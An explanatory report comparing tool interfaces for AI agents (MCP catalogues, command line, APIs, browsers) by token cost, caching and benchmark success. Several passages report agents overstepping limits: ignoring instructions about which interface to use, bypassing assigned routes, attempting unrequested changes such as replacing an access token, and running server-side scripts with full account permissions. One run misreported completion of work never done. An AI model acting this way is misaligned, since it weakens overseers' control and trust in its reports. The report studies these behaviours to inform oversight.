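# How tool interface design shapes the reliability, cost and oversight of AI agents over long sessions

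## How an agent calls tools and why long sessions cost more

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing actions, receiving their results and choosing again. The model only produces text. A separate program, called the scaffolding, sends it the user's request, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used scaffoldings, both mainly for programming.

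The tool interface is how the scaffolding describes actions to the model, how the model requests them and how the results come back. One action can have several interfaces. For example, an agent might look up a customer's order by filling in the fields of a named tool, typing a command into a text shell, or writing a request to the shop's programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the shop's software. The choice of interface can affect how many errors the agent makes, how much text it processes, how well it keeps track of a task that lasts for hours or days, and how easily a person can see or stop what it is doing. Most experiments on these effects date from 2025 and 2026.

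### The loop of model, scaffolding and tool

One pass through the loop is a turn. The scaffolding builds a request from its standing instructions to the model, the descriptions of the available tools and the session so far. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the scaffolding runs it, adds the reply and the result to the end of the session, and sends the whole request again with these additions. The loop usually stops when the model replies without a tool call.

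The scaffolding has to resend everything with each request because a language model retains nothing between requests. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) lists the contents of a request in Cline, an open-source programming agent: the instructions and tool manuals, all earlier user messages and tool results, all earlier model replies, and the newest message or result. All of this has to fit into the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Providers charge for every token the model reads or writes, and a token is often a word or part of a word.

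### One pull request, three interfaces

GitHub is a service where programmers store and review code. To propose a change, a programmer puts it on a branch, which is a separate line of versions of the code. The programmer then opens a pull request, a request for the project's maintainers to merge that branch into another.

An agent can do this through a named tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard by which services publish such tools. The service runs an MCP server, and the scaffolding asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema that states which arguments the tool takes and of what type. The full set is the tool catalogue. In the server that GitHub (2026) publishes, the tool for this job is `create_pull_request`. It requires the repository's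 owner and name, a title, the branch with the changes and the branch to merge into, and it accepts a description, a list of reviewers and a few other settings. With that entry in front of it, the model writes a call of this kind:

```json
{ "name": "create_pull_request",
  "arguments": { "owner": "octocat", "repo": "hello-world",
                 "title": "Fix date parsing",
                 "head": "fix-dates", "base": "main" } }
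```

The scaffolding passes the call to the server, which does the work and sends back a result.

GitHub also has a command-line program, `gh`. An agent with access to a text shell, or command line (CLI), can type:

```
gh pr create --title "Fix date parsing" --body "Accepts 29 February"
```

The command is shorter because `gh` takes the remaining details from the repository where it runs. According to GitHub's *gh pr create* manual page, the changes come from the current branch and the target is normally the repository's default branch, unless the user specifies others. The result therefore depends on the state of the folder the agent is working in. The program also prompts for a title or body if the command omits it, and for where to push the branch if it isn't fully pushed to GitHub. These prompts are meant for a person at a keyboard, so an agent has to know the options that avoid them.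 On success, `gh` prints one line containing the new pull request's address.

A direct API call does without any prepared tool. The agent writes the request itself and sends it from a script or with a general-purpose program such as `curl`, together with a credential that has write permission for pull requests:

```
POST /repos/octocat/hello-world/pulls
{ "title": "Fix date parsing", "head": "fix-dates", "base": "main" }
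```

The sample response in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests* is more than 20,000 characters long and contains a full record of the pull request, its author, its reviewers, both branches and both repositories. A script can discard everything but the address, but if the agent doesn't write the script to do this, the whole record enters the session.

The model learns about an operation from a different source in each case. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes MCP from the command line on this basis: a tool catalogue includes a description of every operation in every request, while the command line relies on what the model learned in training. Manuals, tutorials and decades of online questions and answers cover the common shell programs, so training is usually enough for `git` or `gh`. It is less dependable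 for a company's in-house program, or for an option newer than the model's training text. The agent can then read documentation. Most command-line programs print their own manual on request, and an API has a reference page, which an agent may well need because a direct call has to get every field name right. Documentation takes up no room until the agent reads it, but then it stays in the session and is sent again with every later turn.

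These categories overlap. Scaffoldings normally offer the shell as a named tool, with the command as its main argument, and an MCP server can do the same. Both `gh` and GitHub's MCP server are wrappers around GitHub's API, which an agent can also call from the shell with `curl`. In a trial by Alier Forment and colleagues, the agent had access to GitHub's MCP server and other routes in 21 runs. In four of those runs, it bypassed both the MCP tools and the command-line client and queried the web API directly. An experiment on interfaces therefore has to record which one the agent used, because it may not use the one the researchers assigned.

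The interface also determines how the model learns of a failure. The Model Context Protocol separates errors in the request itself, such as an unknown tool name, from errors in execution, such as a date in the wrong format. Execution errors come back as an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, so that the model can correct the call and try again. GitHub's API returns a numeric status: 201 for success, 403 for a forbidden action, 422 for invalid input. A shell command returns its printed output and an exit status, which is zero on success. But if `gh` opens the pull request and then fails to upload one of several attached images, it exits with an error even though the pull request exists, and an agent that checks only the exit status may try to open it again.

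### The input cost of a session

Resending makes the input of a session grow faster than the session itself. Suppose that the first request holds F tokens (instructions, tool descriptions and the user's task) and that each turn adds g tokens, namely the model's reply and the tool's result. Request number k then holds F + g(k − 1) tokens. Over N turns the sum is:

**total input = N·F + g·N(N − 1)/2**

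Each of the N requests includes the opening, so it counts N times. The history is empty at the first request and grows by g tokens with each later one, reaching (N − 1)g at the last. Over the whole session, this adds up to g·N(N − 1)/2 tokens of history. That total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a session ten times as long has about a hundred times as much history to pay for. The formula simplifies one that Ding and colleagues give for Cline. It holds if nothing is removed from the session and all of it fits in the context window.

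Two hypothetical sessions show when the size of the opening matters and when the tokens added by each turn matter. Each turn adds 1,500 tokens in both sessions. The first session opens with 2,000 tokens, and the second opens with 17,000 because it also includes an MCP catalogue of 15,000 tokens.

| Turns | Total input without the catalogue | Total input with it | Catalogue's share | Last request, with catalogue |
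|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 325,000 | 625,000 | 48% | 45,500 |
| 200 | 30,250,000 | 33,250,000 | 9% | 315,500 |

The catalogue nearly doubles the input in the short session but is a small share of it in the long one. Its cost rises in proportion to the number of turns, while the history's rises with the square of that number, and with these numbers the two are equal at 21 turns. Real openings vary a good deal. Alier Forment and colleagues measured Claude Code's at around 22,000 tokens without any MCP catalogue. The history's cost still overtakes that of a larger opening, but at a later turn.

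Which tool design change saves more tokens depends on the length of the session. Over 20 turns, dropping the catalogue saves 300,000 tokens, and halving what each turn adds saves 142,500. Over 200 turns, dropping the catalogue saves 3 million and halving what each turn adds saves 14.9 million, so the length of tool output matters more. GitHub's 20,000-character API response is about 5,000 tokens, at four characters to a token. If it enters the history at turn 11 of 200, it goes to the model 190 times and adds 950,000 tokens to the session's input. The one line that `gh` prints, at perhaps 20 tokens, adds 3,800.

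Taking fewer turns also reduces total input. If the agent packs two actions into each turn, for instance by joining two shell commands on one line, it finishes the same 200 actions in 100 turns. Total input with the catalogue falls from 33.25 million tokens to 16.55 million, even though each turn now adds 3,000 tokens. Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that models typically asked for only one tool call per request, and they suggested parallel calls to cut both tokens and time.

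### Prompt caching

Nearly all of each request repeats the one before it, and providers charge less for the repeated part. According to OpenAI, a model computes intermediate states for the tokens of a prompt as it reads them, and the provider stores these states. When a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the model reuses the stored states and computes only the rest. If something changes in the middle of the request, the model has to recompute everything from that point on.

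As of December 2026, Anthropic's documentation, *Prompt caching*, lists a standard price for reading text from the cache that is a tenth of the normal input price. Writing text to the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price. Cached reads are cheaper on some newer models, at a twentieth of the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges a tenth on most of its recent models and a twentieth on some. It calculates that, at the usual rate of a tenth, ten requests with the same opening cost 2.15 times as much as one uncached request, compared with ten times as much without caching.

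In the 200-turn example with the catalogue, the model reads 33.25 million tokens, of which only 315,500 are new. If the cache never lapses, the input costs as much as 3.7 million full-price tokens under Anthropic's standard rates, or about 11 percent of the uncached bill. On Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens, caching cuts the input bill from $266 to just under $10.

None of this frees any space in the context window. The last request still holds 315,500 tokens, and when a session outgrows the window, some text has to be removed, however cheap its tokens were. That text may include something the agent needs. For example, MCP has no sessions of its own, so a tool that opens a shopping basket returns an identifier, which the model has to repeat in every later call. If compaction, the replacement of older text by a summary, drops the identifier, the agent can no longer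 access the basket.

Caching also makes it cheaper to keep the interface the same throughout a session. Anthropic caches the tool descriptions first, then the instructions, then the conversation, so editing a single tool description invalidates the entire cache. At turn 150 of the example, such an edit would make nearly all of the 240,500-token request cost 1.25 times the normal price instead of a tenth of it. This is one reason the Model Context Protocol recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now also let the scaffolding add tool descriptions at the end of the conversation, which leaves the earlier text intact.

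Pauses can also make a session cost more. Anthropic's default cache entry lasts five minutes from the start of the request that last used it, and a slow test run or a wait for human approval can take longer than that. The developer then pays to write the whole history to the cache again on the next turn, unless they have chosen the one-hour lifetime, which costs twice the input price for each write.

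### Eight days of token use

Alier Forment and colleagues published the token counts from their own project. Over eight days in August 2026, they used Claude Code to build and run their experiment and revise the analysis, in two sessions of 2,222 and 1,388 turns. The sessions used 1.66 billion input tokens. Of these, 97.1 percent were read from the cache, 48.7 million were written to it, and 6,805 were neither. The model wrote 3.8 million tokens, or one for every 437 input tokens. An average turn sent the model about 460,000 tokens and got back about 1,050.

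Agents commonly read far more than they write, though the ratio varies. Ding and colleagues ran nine models on tasks with MCP tools in the spring of 2025, and their totals give between 18 and 620 input tokens for each output token, depending on the model. The ratio was lowest for models that write out long reasoning, which counts as output.

The eight-day account has no dollar figure because the researchers worked under a subscription. At Anthropic's standard rates, where output costs five times as much as input, roughly two thirds of the bill would go to rereading cached text, a quarter to new input and 8 percent to output. The paper says that, with caching, each additional turn costs roughly as much as its new material alone. That estimate is too low at these rates, because rereading costs more than twice as much as new input. At Claude Fable 5.2's lower rate for cached text, rereading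 would still make up about a third of the bill.

The totals describe one project on one scaffolding. They leave out the benchmark runs, and the second session was still going when the researchers took the count. If the formula's assumptions had held, with every reply staying in the history and all replies equally long, resending the replies alone would have taken about 3.6 billion input tokens. That is more than twice the actual total, which also includes all the tool results. Much of the text must therefore have dropped out of the history.

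## One GitHub task run through seven agent programs

Blog posts and conference talks in 2026 often repeated the claim that MCP uses up to 32 times as many tokens as the command line and succeeds only 72 percent of the time. Both figures come from *MCP is up to 32× more expensive than CLI* (2026) by Scalekit, which sells authentication software for AI agents. Scalekit gave Claude Sonnet 4 five read-only tasks on a public GitHub repository, such as finding its main language and licence or summarising merged pull requests. The agent did each task five times with each of three setups: a shell, a shell plus 800 tokens of tips on `gh`, and GitHub's hosted MCP server with its 43 tools.

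The language question took a median of 1,365 tokens with the plain shell and 44,026 through MCP, or 32 times as many. On the other four tasks the factor was between 4 and 20. It was lowest on tasks that needed more tokens even with the shell, because the catalogue adds a similar amount to every task. MCP added 29,000 to 43,000 tokens on four of the tasks and 73,000 on the other. Scalekit's monthly bills of $3.20 and $55.20 for 10,000 operations don't match these counts. At its stated price of $3 per million input tokens, 10,000 runs of even the lightest task for each interface would cost about $41 with the shell and $968 through MCP.

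All 50 shell runs succeeded, as did 18 of the 25 MCP runs. In the other seven, the connection to GitHub's MCP server timed out. The 72 percent success rate for MCP therefore measures how reliably one remote server responded during the test, not how well the model used the tools. `gh` also sends its requests to GitHub over the network, but to a different server, which did respond. Scalekit overlooks this when it attributes the difference to `gh` running locally, with no remote server to time out.

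Later accounts of the numbers left out this detail. MindStudio's *MCP Servers Use 35x More Tokens Than CLI Tools* gives the same drop from 100 to 72 percent and attributes it to harder tasks. Slides from the June 2026 MCP Dev Summit in Mumbai list 75 runs for each interface. Scalekit has a commercial interest because it is building a gateway, a service that sits between agents and MCP servers, and recommends one as the remedy. Its figures for the gateway, about $5 a month and 99 percent reliability, are estimates.

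### Two benchmarks that disagree

Six days after Scalekit's post, Smithery published the opposite result. Smithery hosts MCP servers, so its interest is also opposite to Scalekit's. *MCP vs CLI Is the Wrong Fight* (Mao and Pradhan, 2026) reports 756 runs by Smithery's team. In one comparison, agents worked with GitHub, the project tracker Linear and Singapore's bus data through either MCP tools or a command-line program with the same operations. They succeeded in 91.7 percent of the MCP runs and 83.3 percent of the command-line runs, and a successful command-line run used 2.9 times as many tokens.

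The choice of command-line program probably explains much of the disagreement. Scalekit's agents used `gh`, which models know from training. Smithery's team generated its program automatically from the API descriptions, so it was new to the agents, which first had to list its commands and read about them. Familiarity also mattered in another of Smithery's tests, where agents had only `curl` and no documentation. They completed 91.7 percent of the GitHub runs, but only 41.7 percent of the bus runs and 16.7 percent of the Linear runs. Descriptions can partly make up for unfamiliarity. In a version of the program with 826 GitHub operations, adding descriptions to the groups of commands raised success from 45.8 to 79.2 percent. Mao and Pradhan acknowledge that a hand-made program might close the remaining gap with MCP.

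The software developer Mario Zechner (2025), in *MCP vs CLI*, had found almost no difference between MCP tools and shell commands. In August 2025 he gave Claude Code a terminal-control program he had written, as an MCP tool in some runs and as a shell command in others, with similarly structured instructions. Claude Code did three tasks ten times with each version and never failed. The runs cost $19.45 and took 51 minutes in total with MCP, compared with $19.95 and 66 minutes with the shell. The shell runs probably took longer in part because Claude Code had a smaller model check every shell command for malicious content but skipped this check for MCP calls. The choice of program mattered more than whether it came as a tool or a command. Zechner also tested two standard terminal programs, and one of them, `screen`, failed all ten runs of one task.

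Zechner wrote both versions, so he had no obvious reason to favor either. He does have a stake in the results of the experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, because its cheapest scaffolding is pi, which he created later in 2025. In *I've sold out*, Zechner (2026) announced that pi now belongs to Earendil, a company in which he holds shares, and that paid additions will follow.

### The same task under seven scaffoldings

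Alier Forment and colleagues ran their experiment in August 2026 because published estimates of MCP's extra cost differed by more than a factor of ten. Their task had six operations on a private GitHub repository, including finding an issue, creating a branch, applying a patch and opening a pull request. A run counted as complete only if the branch, the patch and the pull request existed in the repository and the agent reported a count of files. Checking the repository exposed a repeat run in which the agent opened a pull request, reported the correct file count and exited without an error, but never created the branch or applied the patch.

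The researchers combined seven scaffoldings with five models, though not every model with every scaffolding, making 27 pairs. They listed each pair once with GitHub's MCP server and once with only the command line, for a total of 54 configurations. Eight of these could not run because the scaffoldings pi and Tau have no MCP client, the component that connects to MCP servers. Of the remaining 46 runs, 40 completed the task.

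The largest differences were unrelated to MCP. The runs below used only the command line, with no MCP server connected. The last column shows the runs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that completed the task under all seven scaffoldings.

| Scaffolding | MCP client | Completed runs | Median input tokens | Input tokens with GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | no | 4 | 14,660 | 13,588 |
| Tau | no | 4 | 16,459 | 15,502 |
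| Codex | yes | 4 | 82,378 | 102,031 |
| Hermes | yes | 3 | 83,954 | 74,755 |
| opencode | yes | 3 | 137,800 | 73,486 |
| qwen-code | yes | 4 | 297,649 | 322,868 |
| Claude Code | yes | 2 | 410,797 | 278,455 |

The five scaffoldings with an MCP client all used more tokens than the two without. The gap ranged from 5 times as many (Codex against Tau) to 28 times as many (Claude Code against pi). The 28-fold figure comes from only two Claude Code runs, one of them with Claude Sonnet 5, which no other scaffolding used. With GLM-5.2 alone, the range is 4.7 to 24 times, so the choice of models explains little of the gap. Caching narrows the cost gap somewhat. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, Claude Code's input with GLM-5.2 costs about 15 times as much as pi's, although it contains 20 times as many tokens.

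Pi costs little to run because it sends the model very little text. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (Zechner, 2025) describes its four tools, which read, write and edit files and run shell commands. The tool descriptions and pi's standing instructions come to less than 1,000 tokens. Zechner left out MCP because a popular server's tool descriptions can take up 18,000 tokens. Claude Code's opening prompt is about 22,000 tokens and includes descriptions of 27 built-in tools. With GLM-5.2, Claude Code made 13 tool calls and used about 21,000 tokens per call, so nearly all of its input may have been that opening prompt, sent repeatedly. Pi made six calls and used about 2,300 tokens per call.

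The result seems to come from pi's design rather than some detail of its code, because Tau, an independent program built on the same principles, had a median within 12 percent of pi's. But it doesn't show that supporting MCP makes a scaffolding expensive, because pi and Tau also lack many other features, and the researchers did not measure these separately. They wrongly state that pi cannot acquire an MCP client. In May 2026, cansiny0320 (2026) had published *Pi MCP Adapter*, an extension that adds one. Running pi with and without such an extension would show what MCP costs on a small scaffolding.

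The factor of 28 is also unlikely to hold in long sessions, where the history is longer than the opening prompt. All the completed command-line runs with recorded tool calls used 21 or fewer. Over hundreds of turns, a scaffolding that trims long tool output could make up for a long set of instructions.

### MCP against the command line

Thirteen pairs of scaffolding and model completed the task with both MCP and the command line. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line. The median was 0.93, so MCP used fewer tokens in at least seven of the thirteen pairs.

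The ratio of 29 comes from the smallest model, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, under Codex. With the command line, it made 16 tool calls and used 83,247 tokens. With MCP, it repeated itself often, making 108 calls and using 2.4 million tokens to complete the task. Under Tau, the same model needed 17,416 tokens.

Each ratio compares one run with one other run. To measure how much token counts vary between identical runs, the researchers later ran three repeats of each configuration for the two models they hosted themselves. The highest token count for a configuration was typically 1.5 times the lowest, and in one case 5.4 times. Nine of the thirteen ratios lie between 0.61 and 1.30, where chance alone could explain them. The ratios of 0.43, 1.79 and 2.27 are also within the 5.4-fold difference seen between identical runs, and only the ratio of 29 is clearly beyond it. The experiment therefore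 doesn't show how much MCP affects token use in general, and it could not have detected a moderate difference in either direction.

The result also depends on the task. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, ran 500 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 on 25 GitHub tasks. Creating a branch and opening a pull request cost about 16 cents through MCP and 50 cents with the shell and a long guide to `gh`, because GitHub's MCP server has a tool for each of the two steps. On the hardest tasks, such as working out statistics across milestones and issues, MCP cost more than six times as much as the shell. No single MCP tool handles these tasks, so the agent had to make many calls and read all the results, whereas in a shell it could pipe the output of one command into another. Alier Forment and colleagues tested only a task that ends in a pull request, which is close to the kind that suited MCP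 in Arize's trials.

The way a scaffolding delivers tool descriptions may also affect token use. Codex, qwen-code, Claude Code and opencode send all 44 of the GitHub server's tool descriptions with every request. Hermes sends seven descriptions in total, including one for a tool that looks up the others when the model needs them. Its completed MCP runs used a median of 70,836 tokens, compared with 216,986 for those four scaffoldings.

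This compares four runs of one scaffolding with twelve runs of four others, so anything else that makes Hermes cheap contributes to the difference. Hermes was also cheaper than three of the four on the command line, where there was no MCP catalogue to send. Among the scaffoldings that send the full catalogue, only Codex clearly became more expensive with MCP, but all of them should have if sending it were the main cost. Median costs for Claude Code, qwen-code and opencode were 43, 26 and 5 percent lower with MCP than without it, although the mix of models behind those medians differs.

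### Failures and what they cost

MCP and the command line each failed in 3 of 19 runs. The failed runs cost $0.41 with MCP and $0.06 with the command line, or 12.9 and 2.2 percent of the money spent on each. The gap is much smaller in tokens, 9.8 against 7.3 percent, because the command-line failures happened to involve the cheapest models. The MCP token figure also depends heavily on one successful run, in which Qwen3.6 used 2.4 million tokens under Codex. Without that run, failed runs would account for about 17 percent of MCP tokens.

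In the repeat runs the two interfaces tied again, with 25 of 29 runs completed each. Behind both ties are opposite results for the smallest model and the larger ones:

| Completed runs | Command line | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, main experiment | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Smallest model, repeat runs | 11 of 15 | 13 of 14 |
| Larger models, main experiment | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Larger models, repeat runs | 14 of 14 | 12 of 15 |

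The researchers suggest that small models will soon improve and that most of the remaining failures will be in MCP runs. The evidence for this is thin. Four of the larger models' six MCP failures come from GLM-5.2 under qwen-code, which failed every time. The other two are unrepeated Codex runs with OpenAI models. The researchers also decided to split the results by model size only after seeing where the failures were. The smallest model's command-line failures don't show that it can't use a shell, since it completed 19 of 20 shell-only attempts under the other five scaffoldings.

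The results exclude one failed run of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, in which the MCP server could not log in to GitHub because of a faulty credential. Judging by its cost, completion score and tool calls, the run looked like an ordinary partial failure, and the agent mentioned the login problem only in its closing message. Counting this run would have raised MCP's share of wasted money from 12.9 to more than 40 percent. With a working credential, the agent completed the task.

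Alier Forment and colleagues recommend fixing and repeating runs that fail because of a rejected credential or an unreachable host. Scalekit would have repeated its seven timed-out runs under that rule and might have reported no MCP failures. Timeouts matter to someone who depends on the server every day, but they should be measured separately, over a longer period.

For four of the five models, the paper gives the median completed run as 74,755 to 83,600 tokens in its text but 91,409 to 134,618 in its table. The full dataset is public, so others can check which figures are right.

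### Agents that use another interface than the one assigned

In 21 earlier runs, Alier Forment and colleagues left several routes to GitHub open. Agents used only MCP tools in six runs, only the shell in six, both in six and no tools in three. Telling the agent in the prompt which interface to use made little difference.

CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests software, saw the same behaviour among its customers. It had added a button that copies a prompt for diagnosing a failed build with a new CircleCI command, but more people clicked the button than ran the command. *When MCP is present, it always wins* (Sandoval, 2026) describes the experiment that followed. Claude Sonnet 5 had to diagnose a failed build 27 times under each of ten conditions, with different combinations of CircleCI's MCP server, command line and API. The agent almost always used MCP when it was available,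 even if the prompt told it to use the command line. Without MCP, it preferred the API.

Sandoval then asked the agent to justify its choices. It replied that the API returned structured data and needed no interactive login, but the same was true of the command line. After he added these facts and some example commands to the prompt, the share of sessions that used the command line rose from 0 to 100 percent. He made all the additions at once, so it is unclear whether the facts or the examples caused the change. The agent still preferred MCP when it was available.

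*MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) also found that models with both interfaces almost always used MCP. Yet in Arize's trials, agents told to use only MCP often switched to the shell. On the hardest tasks, only a third of their calls were to MCP tools. In one run, only three of the agent's 71 calls were to MCP, and it used the rest to extract data in the shell from MCP results it had saved to files. Models may have preferred MCP in CircleCI's test partly because the command was unfamiliar, whereas they know `gh` and the common shell programs well. A task that needs a lot of data processing also gives the agent a reason to leave MCP.

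Removing the alternatives worked better than instructions. For their main experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues took away the credentials for the other route. All 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls then used only the command line. Of the 17 recorded MCP runs, 11 used only MCP tools, three Codex runs also used the shell, one opencode run also used a built-in note-taking tool, and two runs never called an MCP tool. If an operator wants an agent to reach a service only through a particular interface, for instance because that interface keeps a log, an instruction in the prompt is not enough while the agent has credentials for another route.

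## Business software reached by tool catalogue, browser or terminal

GitHub's MCP server has tools for opening a pull request and for the steps that lead up to it, but the published tool catalogue for other business software may lack something a task needs. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on three business platforms. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which makes one of the three, a platform companies use for IT support and other internal services. Of the 729 tasks, 330 are on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab, a code-hosting service similar to GitHub, and 207 on ERPNext, an open-source program for accounts, stock and staff records. The tasks include reporting an incident, sorting a list and creating an invoice, and most take only a handful of API calls.

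Three kinds of agent attempted every task. The catalogue agent had the tools of a widely used open-source MCP server for the platform. The browser agent clicked and typed in the platform's web pages. The terminal agent wrote its own API requests in a shell. A program then checked the platform's records, or the agent's answer if the task was to look something up. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task.

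| Model | Catalogue | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

Catalogue agents completed about half as many tasks as browser or terminal agents. When the researchers repeated parts of the experiment, success rates had a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so chance can't explain a gap this large. With three of the four models, browser and terminal agents had nearly the same success rates, but the browser cost two to eight times as much because the model had to read a long description of the page at each step.

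The paper describes catalogue agents as the cheapest of the three, but its figures support this for only two of the four models. The terminal cost less overall with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on GitLab it cost less with all four. The catalogue does even worse when cost is divided by success rate to account for its many failures. Sonnet 4.6 then costs $1.55 per completed task with the catalogue and $0.77 with the terminal. Only Opus 4.6 is still cheaper with the catalogue, at $1.48 against $1.55.

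### An iPad order

One task was to order an iPad Pro from a company's internal shop for employee equipment. The catalogue agent found the iPad, but none of its tools could place an order, so it created a support ticket instead and failed the task. The browser agent reached the right page but had trouble navigating its embedded frames, and still hadn't placed the order after a long, expensive run.

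The terminal agent also made mistakes. Quotation marks in its request caused errors, and it tried API addresses that didn't exist. It then wrote the request to a file, which solved the quoting problem, and tried other addresses until one worked. The order cost about a tenth as much as the browser agent's failed attempt.

The browser agent's failure was unusual. Averaged over the four models, browser agents completed 90.6 percent of the 90 ordering tasks, terminal agents completed 96.1 percent, and catalogue agents completed none.

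Documentation did not always help the terminal agent find the right request. In a similar laptop order, an agent without documentation found an address that accepts the whole order at once. When given ServiceNow's documentation, the agent followed the official procedure of adding the laptop to a cart and checking out. That procedure dropped the software options the task asked for, so the agent failed. Over all 729 tasks, documentation changed the success rate by less than a percentage point with either Claude model, though it helped Sonnet 4.6 on ERPNext, which is less widely used.

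Some tasks suited the browser better. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks on the web page. The terminal agents found what looked like the right address and received a success message, but nothing changed. The feature depends on cookies in the browser. Terminal agents failed all ten of these tasks, while browser agents completed 95 percent. Giving Opus 4.6 both a browser and a terminal raised its overall success rate to 81.4 percent, at $2.22 per task. Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from having both.

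### Missing tools and missing fields

Agents completed the fewest tasks with the largest tool catalogue. With ServiceNow's MCP server, which offered 83 working tools, they completed between 11.5 and 18.5 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. They completed 45 to 49 percent with GitLab's server, which offered 81 tools, and 56 to 69 percent with ERPNext's, which offered seven.

Most of ServiceNow's 83 tools perform one action on one type of record. There are 12 for workflows and 15 for managing software projects, but none for placing an order, reading a dashboard chart or creating a problem record. By the researchers' count, 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed something that no tool could do. ERPNext has fewer, more general tools. Three of them read, create and update documents of any type, so the same tool can create a customer, an invoice or a project. Two others list the document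 types and their fields. On the 126 ERPNext tasks that involved creating something, each of the three agents succeeded on 63 to 65 percent.

To see how much of the gap came from missing tools, Bechard and colleagues also compared the agents on only the 444 tasks they judged feasible for all three. About half of the terminal's lead remained. But a task can be infeasible even when a tool with the right name exists. For example, a tool that creates incidents may accept only a few of the dozens of fields that the API behind it accepts. The ServiceNow server had tools for creating three of the five kinds of record in the tasks, yet catalogue agents completed 2 percent of the record-creation tasks.

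The researchers then replaced the catalogue with a single tool, `api_call`, which can send any request that the platform's API accepts. Its arguments are the request's method, address, content and query. The agent had no shell and no files. The last column below compares the terminal agent with this agent instead of the catalogue agent.

| Model | Terminal's lead, all tasks | Lead on tasks judged feasible | Lead over the single tool, all tasks |
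|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 points | 21.1 points | −0.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5 points | 18.8 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.7 points | 15.3 points | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4 points | 21.5 points | not tested |

The gap disappeared entirely. The single tool was also much cheaper than the terminal, at $0.15 against $0.56 per task with Sonnet 4.6 and $0.25 against $1.22 with Opus 4.6. The catalogue agents had therefore done badly because of what their tools covered, not because they used named tools. MCP wasn't the obstacle either, since the browser agents also got their clicking and typing tools from an MCP server.

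Differences in the prompts may account for a little of the improvement. The single tool's prompt includes instructions for linking to a sorted or filtered ServiceNow list, and the terminal's prompt contains example queries, but the catalogue's prompt has neither. Sorting and filtering make up 80 of the 120 ServiceNow tasks judged feasible for all three agents. The tasks were also short. A shell can save a large result to a file or update dozens of records in one loop, whereas the single tool returns every response to the model and handles one request per call. The researchers expect the single tool to fall behind on work with more data.

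### Consistency and unintended changes

An agent can have a high average success rate and still be unreliable on routine jobs. The ServiceNow tasks consist of 33 types with ten versions each, such as ten different incidents to report. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed about 79 percent of the tasks, but it completed all ten versions of only 40.6 percent of the types. With Sonnet 4.6, it completed all ten versions of 9.1 percent of the types. The catalogue agent never completed all ten versions of any type, whichever model it used.

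The checks looked only for the change the user had requested, so an agent could pass while also altering something else. Bechard and colleagues therefore examined the requests the terminal and catalogue agents had sent. Terminal agents sent 3.3 requests per task to change something, and the platform refused 31 percent of them. Catalogue agents sent 1.2, and the platform refused 2 percent. Much of the difference came from retries. Unrequested changes were rare. When the task was only to look something up, terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs and catalogue agents in 2 of 466. In one such task, the agent had to read an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead.

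On 12 ServiceNow tasks, agents given the narrow catalogue worked around a missing tool by using another to create a script, which ran on ServiceNow's servers with all the permissions of the agent's account. A reviewer would find this harder to follow than an ordinary request for the same data. Bechard and colleagues recommend limiting the account's permissions, because blocking individual shell commands is easy to get around.

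### Fifty long tasks with identical operations

Hou and colleagues, at Scale Labs, objected that in comparisons like ServiceNow's, the terminal agent may have access to different operations than the agent it is compared with. They removed that difference by generating, from every MCP tool, a shell command that called the same function. The agent could look up the commands in their built-in help.

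Their 50 tasks were much longer than ServiceNow's, usually taking 50 to 100 tool calls each. Some were set in a simulated business with about 2,000 records and 113 tools, and the others in one with more than 30,000 records and 140 tools. A language model graded each run against a list of human-written criteria, typically 24. Each model attempted every task at least four times in each of four conditions: MCP tools only, commands only, both for every operation, and a hybrid with commands for broad searches and MCP tools for everything else.

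With Opus 4.6, commands raised the success rate on data-heavy tasks from 8.5 to 17.7 percent. On lighter tasks, commands succeeded less often than MCP, at 7.3 percent against 11.8 percent. If the tasks were split about evenly, each figure comes from roughly 100 runs, and chance alone could produce the difference on the lighter tasks.

With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 completed almost no tasks, but it met about 9 percent more of the criteria with commands than with MCP. Turning reasoning on sharply raised its success and nearly eliminated this difference. The researchers attribute this to fewer mistakes in using tools. Reasoning reduced badly constructed queries with MCP from 36 to 16 percent, so switching to commands had less to improve. It is unclear what these are percentages of. Without reasoning, the figures for all error types add up to 97 percent for MCP and 65 percent for commands,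 a larger difference than 9 percent more criteria met would suggest.

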